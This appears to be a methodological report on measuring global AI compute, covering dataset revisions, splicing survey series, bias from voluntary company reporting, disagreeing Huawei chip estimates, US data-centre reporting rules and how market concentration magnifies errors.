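Epoch AI's headline estimate for Abilene doubled from 509,000 H100e on 27 October 2026 to 1,019,000 on 1 November, but only half of the increase was growth. The other half came from a revision on 28 October, when Epoch AI added Buildings 5 and 6. It now dates both buildings to Oracle's statement of 10 September, 48 days before the revision, so its revised estimate for 27 October is 764,000 H100e.

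The next table shows how many buildings Epoch AI counted as running at Abilene. Each column is a vintage, and each row is a date the vintages describe.

| Date described | Vintage of 15 April | Vintage of 27 October | Vintage of 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2026 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 27 October 2026 | | 4 | 6 |
| 6 November 2026 | | | 8 |

Each column shows growth over time, and each row shows how the estimate for a single date was revised. The latest vintage gives 2, 6 and 8 buildings for the three dates. The headline figures available on those dates were 4, 4 and 8, which would suggest that nothing opened between April and late October.

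Someone who has only the latest file avoids that error but will probably overestimate how much researchers knew at the time. The file lists two buildings for 15 April and doesn't show that Epoch AI had counted four on that day. If a researcher uses the November file to test how well a nowcasting method would have worked in April, the method will look more accurate than it could have been, because the file includes information that nobody had in April.

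The "Buildout progress" label means that Epoch AI's timeline for a site has reached a date on which it expected more capacity, not that anyone saw the chips start running. The log shows progress at Abilene on 1 November, for example, only because Epoch AI had estimated that date for Buildings 7 and 8. If Oracle later gives a different date, that entry will need revision.

### Splicing the Census Bureau's series

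A broader question about AI use created a break in the Census Bureau's series in November 2025. The old question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, gives a rate of 10% for September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% for early November under the new one.

The bureau's old figures still hold for the old question, so this isn't a revision in the strict sense. The change appears as a jump between two dates and is easy to mistake for growth, though probably little of it is real. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the new measure stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, after the jump. AI use is unlikely to have risen 7 points in two months and then hardly at all for six.

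Splicing the old and new figures into a single series means estimating what the old figures would have been with the new question. A researcher can multiply the old figures by the ratio of the two rates (17.3 ÷ 10 = 1.73) or add the difference between the rates (7.3 points).

Both methods treat the whole jump as an effect of wording, although adoption was already rising. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted a trend of 4.4 points a year to the last part of the old series, but warned that his choice of period was exploratory. At that rate, the old question would have given about 10.7% two months later. That makes the wording effect a ratio of 1.62 or a difference of 6.6 points.

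Measured growth depends heavily on the method. Allen found that the old measure rose 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, so it was about 5.7% in September 2024. The table compares that 5.7% with the new measure's 24.6% for early October 2026.

| Treatment of the old series | September 2024 rate | Growth over about two years |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.7% | 4.3-fold |
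| Multiply by 1.73 | 9.9% | 2.5-fold |
| Multiply by 1.62 | 9.2% | 2.7-fold |
| Add 7.3 points | 13.0% | 1.9-fold |
| Add 6.6 points | 12.3% | 2.0-fold |

Multiplying the old rates by a constant makes sense if the old question picked up a fixed fraction of the firms that use AI. Adding a constant makes sense if the firms it missed, such as those that used AI only to write emails, were a fixed share of all firms. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. The missed group was probably smaller in 2024 than in 2025, so adding a constant probably makes the 2024 rate too high and growth too low.

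A single national ratio also fits individual industries badly. Allen found that the jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. These figures imply that the manufacturing rate was about 4.7% under the old question and 12.2% under the new one. Multiplying the old rate by the national ratio of 1.73 would give only 8.2%, a third too low. In professional services, the same method would give about 39%, but the rate under the new question was about 33%. A researcher who needs industry figures should splice each industry separately.

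A statistical agency can avoid most of this guesswork by asking both questions for a while, each to a random half of the sample. With the bureau's roughly 20,000 responses per round, and ignoring survey weights, one round would measure the wording effect to within about 0.8 percentage points with 90% confidence. A researcher without such an overlap can keep the two series separate and calculate growth only within each. This adds no assumptions, but it gives no growth rate for the months around the break.

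### News and noise

If revisions are predictable, users can correct an early estimate before its publisher does. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) tested whether revisions to US gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP, were predictable.

Let p be the first estimate of growth, f the final one and r = f − p the revision. Mankiw and Shapiro distinguish two extremes:

- With noise, p = f + e. The first estimate is the final value plus a measurement error e that has nothing to do with the final value. An unrepresentative early sample could cause such an error.
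- With news, f = p + n. The first estimate already makes the best use of the data available, and n comes from facts that nobody had yet.

Two regressions can tell them apart, where u is whatever the regression leaves unexplained:

r = a + b × p + u

r = c + d × f + u

If revisions are news, a and b are zero, because nothing known at the time predicts the revision. But d is positive, since final growth tends to be high when the news was good. If revisions are noise, d is zero and b is negative, because an unusually high first estimate probably contains a positive error, so the agency will probably revise it down.

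Comparing the variances of first and final figures is another way to check whether revisions reflect news or noise. Final figures vary more than first estimates if revisions add new information, and less if they remove errors.

Mankiw and Shapiro studied 28 quarters of GNP estimates, from 1976 to 1982. The revisions had no significant correlation with earlier estimates, but most of the revisions to growth in current dollars were strongly correlated with later estimates. The standard deviation of that growth rate rose from 4.0 percentage points in the first estimate to 5.7 in the final one. They concluded that GNP revisions were mostly news, though one minor revision, made between 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was predictable. Interest rates and share prices didn't help predict revisions, but Mankiw and Shapiro warned against overemphasising this result because the sample was small.

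Revisions can be large even when they are unpredictable. When the estimate published 15 days after a quarter ended showed no real growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2% a year.

If revisions are news, users should take the latest estimate as it is and widen their interval by the typical size of past revisions. If they are noise, users can improve on the published figure with:

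best estimate of f = a + (1 + b) × p

Suppose quarterly growth in compute averages 26%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the first estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points. Then b is −6² ÷ (8² + 6²) = −0.36, and a is 0.36 × 26 = 9.4 points. If the first estimate is 40%, the best estimate is 9.4 + 0.64 × 40 = 35%. If the revisions were news, the best estimate would stay at 40%. If b is zero but a isn't, the first estimates are too high or too low on average, and users can correct them by adding a to each.

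Preliminary figures for the US money supply were closer to noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest the difference arises because the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses judgement to adjust its GNP estimates before publishing them, while the Federal Reserve may be reluctant to adjust statistics on the money supply, which it also controls. Epoch AI uses judgement too, which might make its revisions more like news. But forecasters tend to correct their errors gradually, so one upward revision often follows another, according to research by William Nordhaus that Mankiw and Shapiro cite. A regression of each revision on the previous one can detect this pattern, but it found no significant evidence of it in GNP.

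AI data are not yet good enough for any of these tests. Epoch AI's TPU update changed many quarters at once, but it came from one set of new assumptions, so it is closer to one observation than to a dozen. Analysts also have to remove revisions caused by changes of definition before testing, as Mankiw and Shapiro did by using a series with the same definition of GNP throughout. At Abilene, both date changes in April 2026 were delays, of about seven weeks and four months. If Epoch AI's opening dates turned out to be too early at many sites, users could add a typical delay to new ones, but two changes made on the same day at one site aren't enough to justify that.

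### Saved vintages and full counts

Researchers can test revisions or past nowcasts only if someone has kept the old vintages. Epoch AI publishes the current vintage of its data centre file at a fixed web address, and its suggested citation includes the date of access. Readers can tell from that date which vintage an author used, but they can't recover the numbers from it. Epoch AI's log helps, although it covers only major changes. The safest practice is to save a dated copy of the file with every analysis and to note the cause of each large change.

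Saved copies also help when a dataset gains new sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a dataset of 13 sites, which had grown to 96 by late November 2026. Much of the growth in the dataset's total therefore comes from sites that Epoch AI has added, so a researcher measuring construction should compare the same sites in both periods.

US payroll statistics show what a more complete system of revision looks like. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment from a sample of employers. Nearly all employers also file unemployment insurance tax reports, which provide an almost full count, but these arrive too late to replace the monthly survey. Once a year, the bureau therefore realigns its estimates to the full count. It calls this a benchmark revision, and the bureau calculates it for March of each year:

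benchmark revision = full count − survey estimate

The bureau publishes a preliminary figure in late summer or early autumn and a final one the next February.

| March of | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 |
| 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 |

The figures for 2024 come from HR Brew (2025), and the final figure for 2025 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement*. Even a realignment to a nearly full count needs revising, and the one for 2024 was revised by more than a quarter.

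These revisions are small relative to total employment, with an average size of 0.2% over ten years according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025). They can still change estimated job growth a lot. NDTV Profit's *US Job Growth Marked Down 79,000 In Preliminary Estimate* reports that employers had appeared to add 211,000 jobs in the year to March 2026. The downward revision of 79,000, about 0.1% of total employment, removed 37% of that growth.

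Preliminary revisions have been downward in seven of the past eight years. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, at least seven of eight would be downward only 3.5% of the time, so the survey may tend to overestimate employment. But the pattern is hard to use for forecasting. Before the 2026 announcement, the median forecast in a Bloomberg survey of economists was an upward revision of 183,000.

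AI compute has no full count of this kind, but a researcher who gets a reliable total from a company can do a smaller realignment. The researcher then has to decide how far back to apply it. Suppose a dataset shows a company's stock rising from 1 million chips to 2 million over a year, and the company then discloses that it had 1.8 million at the end of the year. If the starting figure was right, the company added 0.8 million chips instead of 1 million. Spreading the correction evenly lowers the four quarter-end estimates by 50,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 200,000. If the error came from a wrong price or power figure that also affected earlier years, the starting figure is too high as well. Lowering it by the same 10%, to 0.9 million, leaves the growth rate unchanged.

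## Bias from voluntary reporting

Researchers can allow for late figures until they arrive, but figures that a company chooses to withhold may never arrive. The companies that withhold figures often differ from those that publish them, and a larger dataset won't remove the resulting bias if the same kinds of company still don't report.

### Why silence is informative

Companies tend to publish a figure when it makes them look good, helps them raise money or helps them respond to a rival. OpenAI published its power capacity after two years of rapid growth, and gave investors an estimate of Anthropic's capacity to show its lead. But it announced no new ChatGPT milestone for six months while growth was behind plan.

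*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company may attract investors by announcing a large system but may prefer to keep rivals uncertain about what it has. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers, so they gain from publicity about successful installations. Cloud companies that design chips for their own data centres have little reason to describe more than a few large systems.

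A simple example shows how these drawbacks of publishing bias the published figures. Suppose companies' capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 units, and publishing helps competitors enough to hurt a company as much as losing 20 units would. Investors assume each silent company has the average capacity of all silent companies. A company with 40 units then does equally well either way. If it publishes, it gets credit for 40 units but loses the equivalent of 20. If it stays silent, investors assume it has 20, the average of the silent companies, which have between 0 and 40.

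The companies that publish are therefore the ones above 40 units. Their average is 70, while the average for all companies is 50, so a researcher who assumed that silent companies resemble the others would overestimate the total by 40%. If publishing had no downside, the largest silent company would always gain by publishing, then the next largest, until almost every company had published. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops early in the AI industry because publishing does have a downside and because outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company has a figure to publish.

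The bias can also favor smaller systems. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. An owner of smuggled chips has more to lose from publicity if it holds a lot of them, so the missing Chinese systems could be larger than the visible ones. Pilz and colleagues kept their method of finding Chinese systems private because some Chinese websites had vanished or started carrying malware after public reports cited them.

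### The record on training compute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and nine of its indicators concern compute. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

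Much of the 2024 improvement came after the index team asked companies to report on themselves. Several companies then disclosed their training compute and hardware for the first time. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports and the team compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The companies that wrote their own reports scored much higher, so a low score can reflect a lack of effort as well as a wish to hide something.

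Companies also stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6.00 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but gave no such figure in 2025, although it had one of the three highest scores that year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. If a researcher recorded AI21's 2024 figure and left 2025 blank, the gap would reflect a change in disclosure and couldn't be used to infer how much compute the company used.

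The earlier score of 58 and the later score of 40 aren't directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and scored a different set of companies. But they left the compute indicators largely unchanged, and most companies they scored in both years got lower scores the second time. Meta's score halved and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds.

A company's past openness doesn't reliably predict whether it will keep reporting. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Yet OpenAI published its power figures in 2026. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, they will disclose whatever is easiest, which probably doesn't include training compute.

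### How much the supercomputer dataset covers

Pilz and colleagues tried to count AI supercomputers using only public sources. They ran automated searches for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, used a language model to extract possible systems from more than 20,000 websites, and checked the results by hand. They included systems that stood on one campus and, when they opened, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. They found 501 that started operating between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI now maintains the collection as *Data on GPU clusters* (2025).

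They estimated coverage by comparing their totals with outside estimates.

| What they compared | In the dataset | Outside estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and H200s | 830,000 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 18 to 33% |
| Nvidia A100s | 234,000 | 1.5 to 3 million | 8 to 16% |
| AMD MI300s | 72,000 | 400,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia H20s | None | 1 million | 0% |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | Over 4 million | Under 4% |
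| All chips | 1.2 million | 9.6 to 13.1 million | 9 to 13% |
| Chips owned by eight large companies | 340,000 | 2.09 to 2.47 million | 14 to 16% |
| China's 16-bit operations per second, end of 2024 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 20% |

Pilz and colleagues state that their dataset covers 20 to 37% of H100s and H200s, slightly more than their own counts imply. They also looked for the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for about half. From all this, they concluded that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

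Most rows give a share of chips, which differs from the share of capacity because the dataset covers the fast H100 much better than the slow H20. For Nvidia and AMD chips together, coverage is roughly 13 to 20% by chip count but 16 to 26% by capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e). The outside estimates are also uncertain. The top of the range for H100 production is 1.8 times the bottom, and Pilz and colleagues warn that they couldn't verify the companies' totals and that some sources contradict each other.

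If the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the true total and contains X, the true total is between 5X and 10X. Growth is just as uncertain unless coverage stays constant. A rise in coverage from 10% to 20% doubles the observed total even if nobody installs new chips.

Changes in coverage distorted the growth measured in the Chinese data. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the total performance of the Chinese systems in the dataset grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's estimate for the whole country grew only 1.7-fold. The difference arose because coverage increased from 10% to 20%. From 2020 to 2023, the dataset understated growth, showing a 4-fold increase compared with IDC's 5.6-fold, because coverage fell from 14% to 10%. Pilz and colleagues correctly describe their Chinese coverage as consistently between 10 and 20%, but changes within that range were enough to double one year's apparent growth.

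Their best-known result, that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, depends less on total coverage. It uses only systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened, which companies have more reason to publicise. The result would still be wrong if some of the largest systems had stayed secret. Only half of the largest training runs could be matched to a system in the dataset, which suggests that some did.

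### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the error when the members of a population decide for themselves whether to report:

mean of the reporters − mean of everyone = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between reporting (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the value in question.
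- f is the share of units that report.
- σ is the standard deviation of the value across the whole population.

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. The covariance between reporting and the value is f times the error, and the standard deviation of reporting is √(f × (1 − f)). Dividing the covariance by this standard deviation and by that of the value gives ρ, and rearranging gives the formula.

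If 15% of units report, the middle term is √(0.85 ÷ 0.15) = 2.38. Suppose the world has 1,000 AI sites with an average of 15,000 H100e and a standard deviation of 30,000, and 150 of them report. If larger sites are somewhat more likely to report, with a correlation of 0.2, the error is:

0.2 × 2.38 × 30,000 = about 14,300 H100e

The average reporting site then has 29,300 H100e, almost twice the true average. The 150 voluntary reports are about as informative as four sites chosen at random, which would typically give an error of about 15,000 H100e. Even a much weaker correlation of 0.05 gives an error of about 3,600 H100e, compared with a standard error of about 2,300 for 150 random sites.

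The 10 to 20% estimated by Pilz and colleagues can't be used for f in this formula, because it is a share of capacity and f is a share of units, here sites. The two shares can differ widely. The 150 sites in the example are 15% of all sites but hold 4.4 million of the 15 million H100e, or 29% of capacity. A researcher who divided 4.4 million by 0.15 would estimate a world total of 29 million H100e, nearly double the true total.

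Nobody can calculate ρ from the reporting sites alone, because it also depends on the sites that don't report. The identity can still show how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a result. It also shows that if ρ, f and the ratio of σ to the mean stay the same, the reporters' average is too high by the same percentage every year, so its growth rate is correct even though its level is not. The withdrawals in the transparency index and the jump in Chinese coverage are reasons to doubt that reporting habits are that stable.

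### Huawei's output in 2025

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production differ more than those for any other large chip designer. Most of the chips are Ascend 910Bs or the newer, faster 910Cs. Epoch AI lists the main estimates for 2025. Its own figures imply that a 910B equals about 0.35 H100e and a 910C about 0.77, and the table converts each estimate at those rates.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
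|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | No split | No split | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The highest chip count is four times the lowest, and the gap in compute could be nearly eightfold, depending on which chips the Commerce Department counted. Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's chip counts differ by only 13%, but Bernstein's mix of chips gives about 30% less compute than SemiAnalysis's.

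Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, whereas Huawei also used processor dies from TSMC and imported memory. In that case 200,000 and 805,000 could both be right, and their average of about 500,000 would not be an estimate of either count. The department also runs the export controls, so a low figure makes its policy look effective. SemiAnalysis sells research and has no similar stake in the answer, but outsiders can't check all of its sources.

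Epoch AI favours SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is far more detailed and because Epoch AI saw the other analysts' figures only in press reports. This is reasonable, but Bernstein's and the Commerce Department's estimates both fall outside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, so the interval reflects confidence in SemiAnalysis more than the disagreement among all the sources.

The choice of estimate hardly affects the world total, because the lowest and highest estimates differ by at most about 480,000 H100e, less than 4% of the roughly 13 million added worldwide in 2025. But it largely determines the figure for China's own chip production.

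### Weighting, scaling and bounds

Survey statisticians usually correct for non-response by weighting. If they know how likely each unit was to report, they can estimate the total as:

total = sum of (reported value ÷ probability of reporting)

Suppose large cloud companies report half of their sites and smaller companies report a tenth. If the reported sites total 5 million H100e for the large companies and 0.5 million for the smaller ones, the estimated combined total is 10 + 5 = 15 million. This assumes that the reported sites in each group are typical of that group. If smaller companies publicise only their best sites, which are twice the average size, their true total is 2.5 million, not 5 million, and the combined estimate is 20% too high.

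Weighting also can't help with a group in which nobody reports, because any weight multiplied by zero is still zero. Public sources credit Amazon with 200,000 H100s bought in 2024 and Apple with 180,000 in total, but Pilz and colleagues had no confirmed H100s for either.

A second remedy is to scale the whole dataset up to an outside total. This adds no evidence about the total itself, which comes entirely from the outside figure. Scaling may help divide a known total among countries or companies if coverage is similar for each, but coverage differs among companies. Dividing every company's chips by 15% would turn Meta's 149,000 H100s into 993,000, almost three times the 350,000 in public claims, and Google's 8,000 into 53,000, less than a third of the 170,000 it reportedly bought in 2024. A researcher who needs figures for individual companies is better off using the public claims.

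Analysts can put bounds on the true total without guessing what non-reporting companies are like. The observed total is a lower bound if it includes no double counting or unfinished systems. An upper bound has to come from other data, such as chip production or industry revenue.

Bounds on a share can be very wide. The United States has about 75% of the performance in the supercomputer dataset. If the dataset holds 15% of the world's capacity and the rest could be anywhere, the true American share is between 11% (0.15 × 0.75) and 96% (0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85). Both extremes are implausible, but the data alone don't exclude them.

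Assuming that the dataset covers between 10 and 20% of each country's performance narrows the range. The United States has five times as much performance as China in the dataset, so under this assumption the true ratio is between 2.5 and 10. If coverage in each of two successive years is also between 10 and 20%, an observed doubling could reflect anything from no growth to fourfold growth. Pilz and colleagues think that their country shares are broadly representative, and their coverage estimates for China and the United States are similar. The true ratio is close to five only if actual coverage is similar too.

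### Compulsory reporting in the United States

Recent surveys in Texas show that responses depend heavily on whether companies can refuse. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, June 2026) reported that less than a third of companies had answered a state agency's survey. The governor then ordered an audit and paused approvals for new, large data centre projects until it was finished. The audit covers 247 large and 214 medium projects, each of which had to answer more than 250 questions (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, promised to keep individual answers confidential.

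The response rate was 95%. ERCOT then asked the developers for permission to publish their individual answers about matters such as energy and water use. By 3 December, the developers of only six projects had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks some developers objected to revealing exact locations, so it will now ask only for the county.

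In Meng's identity, the term √((1 − f) ÷ f) is 0.23 when 95% of projects report and 8.7 when six of 461 do. The same correlation between reporting and energy use would therefore produce an error 38 times as large in the public data as in ERCOT's confidential file. ERCOT's planned aggregate report should be much more reliable than the six individual ones. But even a complete audit of projects doesn't measure running capacity. By late July, large users had requested 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, and developers won't build all of that.

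The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is moving from voluntary to regular data collection. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and asked each for data on at least one site, so a company could choose to report only its most efficient data centre. In correspondence publicised in April by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), EIA told the senator that the clearance it was using required the pilots to be voluntary and that it planned to develop a mandatory survey afterwards.

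On 27 November EIA proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 filers, as Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) identifies the form as EIA-872 and says collection should start in 2027. As of early December the survey is still a proposal. EIA halted an earlier survey, of cryptocurrency miners, in 2024 after two of them sued, as Kearney reported.

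If EIA makes the survey compulsory, the responses would greatly improve the data on power, including for smaller sites that satellite searches miss. Researchers would still have to work out which sites run AI and which chips they contain, because newer chips provide much more compute per megawatt. EIA would also need to publish enough detail for outsiders to separate AI sites from ordinary data centres.

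Several bills would go further, though none had become law by early December:

- The Data Center Oversight Act would make operators disclose their ownership, energy and water use to EIA, which would publish information about them. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, reports fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports.
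- The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from AI data centres above 50 MW. The 2024 version was voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new one would let companies keep confidential commercial information out of the public reports, and the details of their chips might well qualify.

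Both bills lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

These measures concern energy and the environment, and the United States has less in place for compute. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e. When the order was revoked, the Commerce Department had not yet adopted its proposed rule for quarterly reports. No federal requirement appears to have replaced it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, but it requires developers to publish safety documents, not compute figures. The European Union requires developers to notify it of their training compute but doesn't publish the figures,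 so American researchers still depend on what developers choose to disclose.

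## When a few large companies dominate the data

Even if every company reported, a few of them would determine most totals for AI compute. A 10% error in Nvidia's figures changes the world total more than leaving out Huawei.

### How concentrated AI compute is

In the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia accounted for 61% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025, Google 20%, Amazon 10%, AMD 5% and Huawei 3%. Epoch AI later cut its Trainium2 estimates, which would raise Nvidia's share to about 64% and lower Amazon's to about 6%.

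Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a newsletter, Epoch AI put their share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60%. The double counting of Oracle's chips probably explains the difference, since the five companies' compute is 71% of the correct world total but 68% of the inflated one.

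Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and its own TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's share, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Its position as the largest owner therefore depends heavily on the model used to estimate TPU compute. If that model overestimated TPU compute by 36%, the size of the January revision, Google would have about 4 million H100e instead of 5 million.

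The leading developers use a smaller share. Epoch AI's medians for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the world's running compute if installation takes one quarter, and 51% if it takes two. The share may be rising quickly. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, which doubles their share in about two and a half years.

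### The effective number of reporters

A count of reporters doesn't show how much a total depends on the largest ones. The effective number of reporters does:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²)

Each s is one reporter's share of the total. Five equal reporters have an effective number of 5. With shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5%, which are close to the chipmakers' shares of sales, it is:

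1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 2.4

The effective number determines how far independent errors cancel out. If every company's estimate has the same percentage standard error, the total's standard error is that percentage divided by the square root of the effective number. With these unequal shares, independent 20% errors leave a 13% error in the total, compared with 9% if the five companies had equal shares. A researcher would have to reduce each company's error to 14% to get the total's error down to 9% with the unequal shares.

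The five developers are much closer in size than the five chipmakers. Their effective number is 4.5, so independent errors in their estimates cancel out almost as much as they would for five companies of equal size. Chinese chip production is much more concentrated. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply about 530,000 H100e from Huawei and 29,000 from Cambricon, an effective number of 1.1. A 20% error in the Huawei figure causes a 19% error in the combined total even if the Cambricon figure is exact.

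Economists use the same arithmetic for real changes in output. If an economy had a million equal firms, and each firm's output independently moved by 20%, total output would move by only 0.02%. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that events at individual firms can contribute to recessions and booms when a few firms are far larger than the rest, as they are in practice. He found that events specific to the 100 largest American firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in output growth. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms also help explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies.

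AI compute is far more concentrated than the American economy. If Nvidia has 60% of sales and Google 20%, a 20% fall at Nvidia lowers the industry total by 12%, as much as a 60% fall at Google. A delayed Nvidia product can therefore look like an industry-wide slowdown. A forecaster should check what happened at Nvidia before treating one weak quarter as evidence about AI investment in general.

### Companies that start or stop reporting

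When reporting companies differ greatly in size and growth, measured growth can change more because one company starts or stops reporting than because of anything that happened in the industry. Suppose companies A, B and C have 60, 20 and 20 units of compute. A's compute doubles, B's grows fivefold and C's triples, so the true total rises from 100 to 280, or 2.8-fold.

A matched panel includes only the companies that report in both periods. The table compares it with the raw total when A and B report at the start.

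| What happens | Reported at the start | Reported at the end | Growth in the raw total | Growth in the matched panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B keep reporting | 80 | 220 | 2.75-fold | 2.75-fold |
| B stops | 80 | 120 | 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| C starts | 80 | 280 | 3.5-fold | 2.75-fold |

When C starts reporting, the final total becomes complete, but the raw growth rate becomes less accurate because the starting total still lacks C. The matched panel removes almost all of this error. It is less accurate when B stops reporting, because only A remains in the panel and A grew more slowly than the others.

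Using the matched panel amounts to assuming that companies outside it grew as fast as those inside. A researcher can avoid that assumption by giving a range. If B probably grew between onefold (no growth) and sixfold, then A and B together probably grew between 1.75-fold and 3-fold. That range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 2.75, which both single estimates miss.

Epoch AI's sales table has a large jump of this kind in the first quarter of 2024, when its figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin. The raw total rises 73%, from 534,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2023 to 925,000 in the next. The total for Nvidia and Google, the two companies present in both quarters, rises by only 30%.

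Over a longer span, a researcher can calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring periods and multiply the results. Each calculation uses every company that reported in both periods, so a new reporter counts from its second report. If A, B and C all report in the following year and their total doubles, the chained estimate is 2.75 × 2 = 5.5-fold, compared with true growth of 5.6-fold.

Matched panels also miss real growth when a company is new to the market and not just to the data. Until the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed all TPUs to Google. It then expected Anthropic to buy about a gigawatt of them in 2026, roughly 600,000 chips or 1.4 million H100e. A matched panel of 2025's chip owners would exclude Anthropic's purchases, even though they add to the world's compute. Before dropping a newcomer, the researcher therefore needs to check whether it had any compute in the earlier period.

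A company can also change which customers it includes in a figure. Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about 50% of its data center revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Two quarters later, it said "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%. Epoch AI thinks the first group was Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that the second also included Meta, which had been buying about 13%. So the original four's share had probably fallen to a little over 40%, though the two statements look almost identical.

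### Estimates that share a source

Several estimates of the same quantity can agree because they all depend on one person's remark. Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion is the clearest case in the chip data, and its influence extends well beyond the sales estimates:

1. Epoch AI's own estimate of Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would have bought 5 million chips at Huang's implied price of $25,000.
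2. Epoch AI raised its assumed prices, partly because of Huang's figure for the number of chips. Its model then gave 4.3 million.
3. Epoch AI divides the resulting chip sales among owners. It also uses Nvidia's sales mix to estimate which chips CoreWeave bought.
4. Epoch AI uses the same sales mix to convert OpenAI's power capacity into H100e.
5. Epoch AI starts from the sales dataset again when it estimates how much of the world's chip manufacturing and memory supply AI uses.

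If Nvidia had really sold 5 million Hoppers, the estimate of world sales would be about 700,000 H100e too low. OpenAI's estimated compute would be slightly too high, because more of its fixed power capacity would have gone to older, less efficient chips. Both errors would make OpenAI's estimated share of the world total too high. Comparing the datasets wouldn't reveal the mistake.

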